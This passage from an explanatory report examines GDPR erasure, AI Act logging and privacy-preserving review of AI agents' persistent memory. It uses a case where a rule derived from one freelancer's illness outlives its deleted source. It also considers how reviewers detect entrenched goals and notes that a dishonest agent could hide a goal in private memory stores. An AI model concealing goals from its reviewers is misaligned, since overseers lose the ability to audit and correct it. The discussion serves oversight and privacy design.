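Provenance matters most for the third summary, which a search would miss because it contains neither Karim's name nor any mention of illness. A record linking each summary to its source would identify it. The same records can show which other companies received the data, and Article 19 requires the employer to tell them about the erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Without such records, even a simple deletion is hard to verify. France's council on AI and digital affairs gives the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent and can't tell whether the agent's memories still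 contain it (CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026)).

Whether the company has to delete the third summary depends on how many freelancers it uses. If Karim is the only one, the rule is still about him. If there are twenty, it probably isn't personal data, and the company may keep it. The rule would then remain after the record of its only evidence, one man's temporary illness, had been deleted, and nobody could later find out why freelancers never get urgent work. The company should trace the summaries before it deletes anything and decide then whether to keep the rule. It can record the decision without the medical details, for example as "withdrawn because its source no longer supports it."

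The embedding has to be deleted because attackers can sometimes recover text from one. Deleting information from the audit log is harder, since the log's value as evidence depends on nobody being able to change it. In a system like SSGM, which uses a permanent log to correct working memory, the next correction could restore the record of Karim's illness.

Blockchains, shared databases designed so that past entries can't be changed, raise the same difficulty. The EDPB's 2025 draft guidelines advised against storing personal data in a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles, according to EFDPO's *EDPB adopts guidelines on processing personal data through blockchains* (2025). Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that the EDPB, which issued the final version in July 2026, now accepts that correcting personal data may sometimes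 require erasing it instead of adding a later correction. This complicates matters for memory systems that keep an old fact and mark it as superseded. They may be able to keep an old version number this way, but perhaps not a false statement about someone.

The best solution is to keep personal details out of the log. The log can hold a random identifier, the time, the writer and the type of change, while the text sits in a separate store from which the company can erase it. The redaction tool in Managed Agents has a similar effect. Storing a hash in place of the text is riskier, because somebody who suspects that Karim was ill could hash a few likely sentences and look for a match. Slaughter and May adds that the EDPB's guidelines don't settle when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous.

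If a dream had processed Karim's memory, the employer would have more places to check: the old store, the new store, the original session transcript and the dream's transcript.

### Exceptions to erasure and the AI Act's logs

People can demand erasure under Article 17 only on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data, had no right to use it, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. Even when a ground applies, Article 17(3) has exceptions, three of which could matter for memory.

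A company may keep what it needs for legal claims. If a release failed after an agent skipped the tests, the notes that led it to skip them may be evidence. But the company should be able to point to an actual or likely dispute, since almost any record might be useful in some imaginable lawsuit.

The right to erasure has an exception for research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. A team studying how goals spread between agents might rely on it, with safeguards such as replacing names with codes. But the team would rarely need Karim's medical details, and deleting one memory would not usually seriously impair a study of thousands.

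The remaining exception is for data that EU or national law requires a company to keep. The EU's AI Act has such a requirement for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use them to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A coding agent normally wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably would. The Act doesn't plainly require companies to keep the full text of every memory, so a log of changes without the text might be enough for some systems.

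These duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed most high-risk obligations for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until the duties apply, a company probably can't refuse an erasure request by citing the AI Act's logging requirements.

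No exception exists for AI safety or audit trails as such. Article 18 offers a partial alternative in which a company keeps the data but mostly stops using it, for example while someone disputes its accuracy. For an agent's memory, this would mean hiding the entry from searches while a reviewer investigates.

### What regulators recommend

Regulators mostly advise keeping agents' memory in small, separate stores. CIANum recommends giving each agent its own memory, with no automatic access to the others', and limiting its size or making its entries expire. This would also slow the spread of a bad conclusion. But CIANum also suggests comparing agents' memories to catch outdated or inconsistent data about a user, which requires access to more than one agent's memory.

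AEPD would let a company stop a user's memory from influencing certain decisions, such as which tools an agent may use, while still letting it personalize how the agent works. This is close to limiting what a memory may authorize. It would probably have kept Marcus's private habits from influencing the catalog settings if the developer had marked those settings in advance. AEPD also recommends catalogs of what is in memory, deletion schedules, and a way to switch off persistent memory for risky tasks.

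AEPD notes that logs let a company trace an agent's actions and answer people's requests, but can also amount to surveillance of the employees who use the agent. A language model that serves many departments is a particular concern, because its logs could collect personal data from all of them. AEPD proposes that the model log only each request's origin and type, and that each department's own system keep the content under its own rules. A reviewer could then investigate one project without opening everyone else's records, but would find it harder to notice the same idea appearing in several departments.

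Article 22 gives people rights over significant decisions based solely on automated processing, such as an automatic rejection for a job. CIANum warns that a decision still falls under this rule if a person approves it only as a formality, and AEPD lists what a real reviewer needs, including authority, training, independence and enough time. A manager who approves 97% of an agent's rejections without reading them would be a weak safeguard, both legally and in practice.

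Much of this guidance is preliminary. The ICO's report, published in January, offers early thoughts rather than detailed recommendations (Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026)). It mainly finds that a system's design affects how the law applies and how easily people can use their rights. The EDPB's recent work on generative AI concerns training data more than agents, and in July CIANum urged the EDPB to write recommendations for developers and users of agents. The EDPB and the European Commission have also been drafting joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, which the EDPB committed to for 2026 in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

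Regulators have begun to advise users too. In October, the AEPD urged people to review their agents' memory and history and not to give agents permanent authorizations (Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026)). Avoiding permanent authorizations is sound advice for more than privacy, because a permission with no end date is one of the most dangerous things an agent can store in memory.

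### When a court requires a company to keep deleted data

A US copyright case shows how a legal duty to keep records can override users' deletions. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI, argued that users' conversations might contain evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including temporary chats and business customers' data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted after 30 days (Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26 (Gülen, 2025).

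The order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most companies that built products on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Deleted chats disappeared from users' accounts, but OpenAI kept them in a separate, restricted system. Customers with a zero data retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

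An order Judge Wang filed on October 9 ended OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations as of September 26. Willison (2025) reports that logs OpenAI had already saved would remain accessible under the order, and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. In October, OpenAI said it still held some data from April to September 2025 but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

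The publishers then obtained some conversations. They had first sought 120 million chat logs, and OpenAI had offered 20 million (The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025)). When OpenAI objected to handing over the full sample, arguing that 99.99% of it was irrelevant, Judge Wang ordered it to remove identifying details and hand over all 20 million logs. She later refused to reconsider, finding the logs relevant and the privacy safeguards sufficient (eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*).

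The dispute was about conversations, but a court could demand an agent's memory history for similar reasons, and only data the company no longer has would be safe from such an order. For European users, a US order wouldn't by itself count as a legal obligation under Article 17(3), which refers to EU and national law. The exception for legal claims might still apply, so a company could face two courts that disagree about the same deleted note.

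### Ways to review memory with less intrusion

Each way of protecting people's privacy also removes information that a reviewer could use to find an entrenched goal.

| Method | What the reviewer sees | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the user concerned | The memories of the user's own agent | Patterns across users, and habits that suit the user |
| Automated screening | Entries that a program flags | Goals in ordinary wording |
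| Aggregate statistics | How often similar entries appear | Rare goals and the reasons for them |
| Redaction before human review | Entries without names or sensitive details | Who gave a permission, and why |
| Short retention | Recent entries and versions | Slow changes and the original evidence |

When users review an agent's memory, they see little that they haven't already seen. Ana has read Karim's email, so she learns nothing new from the agent's note about it. But the note describes Karim, and Ana might approve "Karim is slow to reply" because it matches her experience, even though Karim would have objected.

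Automated screening lets a company check every memory without showing most of them to its staff. The screening still counts as processing under the GDPR, and the flagged entries need protection too. But a filter for sensitive phrases would miss a memory like "Don't give urgent testing to freelancers," because nothing in the wording suggests that it came from somebody's illness.

Aggregate statistics can protect individuals more strongly. One technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to each total so that nobody can tell whether any one person contributed to it. For a count in which each user adds at most one, a common version adds noise with this standard deviation:

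noise = √2 / ε

Smaller values of ε give more privacy. With ε = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.8. If 300 users' agents propose the same note, the published total will probably be within a few of 300, and the pattern will be obvious. If only two do, the noise could easily hide them. The refusal in Anthropic's shared notebook was in a single store, so statistics like these would almost certainly have missed it.

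Redaction leaves the rule readable but can remove what a reviewer needs to judge it. "Ruth said there's no need to run the tests" and "a visitor said there's no need to run the tests" could both become "a person said there's no need to run the tests." Replacing names with roles, such as "release manager," preserves the difference. In a small team, a role still identifies someone, so the GDPR still applies. Redaction can also fail unnoticed. In one case, an agent's supposedly redacted answer about a patient still mentioned dermatology.

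Short retention reduces what a company can leak, misuse or have to hand over in a lawsuit. It also destroys the early versions that would show how a guess became a rule. And it may not remove the rule, because each rewrite can restart the time limit, as each use can in Copilot Memory. The content could then last forever while the evidence disappears on schedule. A better rule would make a new memory expire no later than the earliest of its sources:

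expiry(new memory) ≤ min expiry(sources)

The record of Karim's illness and everything derived from it would then expire together, unless a person decided to keep one of the summaries. The drawback is that useful lessons would also expire unless someone renewed them.

The strictest option is to keep nothing, but this rules out some kinds of review. According to Anthropic's documentation, zero data retention doesn't cover dreaming unless customers host Managed Agents themselves, because the service keeps session transcripts until somebody deletes them. Dreaming needs those transcripts to find mistakes that recur across sessions. A company that wants both dreaming and zero data retention has to host the agents itself. Otherwise, it can accept retention and delete the transcripts soon after each dream.

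A company can combine these methods so that people read personal details only when there is a reason. A program screens every entry and publishes noisy totals, and users answer questions about their own preferences. A trained reviewer then sees a redacted version of whatever remains suspicious. If the redacted version isn't enough, a second person can authorize opening the original, and the system logs who read it. Storing working rules apart from facts about people also helps, because a reviewer can then read all the rules without learning about anyone's health.

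The private stores should still be screened, even though they are kept separate. If reviewers never looked at notes marked as medical or personal, a dishonest agent could easily hide a goal there, and an honest one could misfile a goal there. A program can check those notes for instructions about how the agent should work and report when it finds one, without showing anyone the rest.
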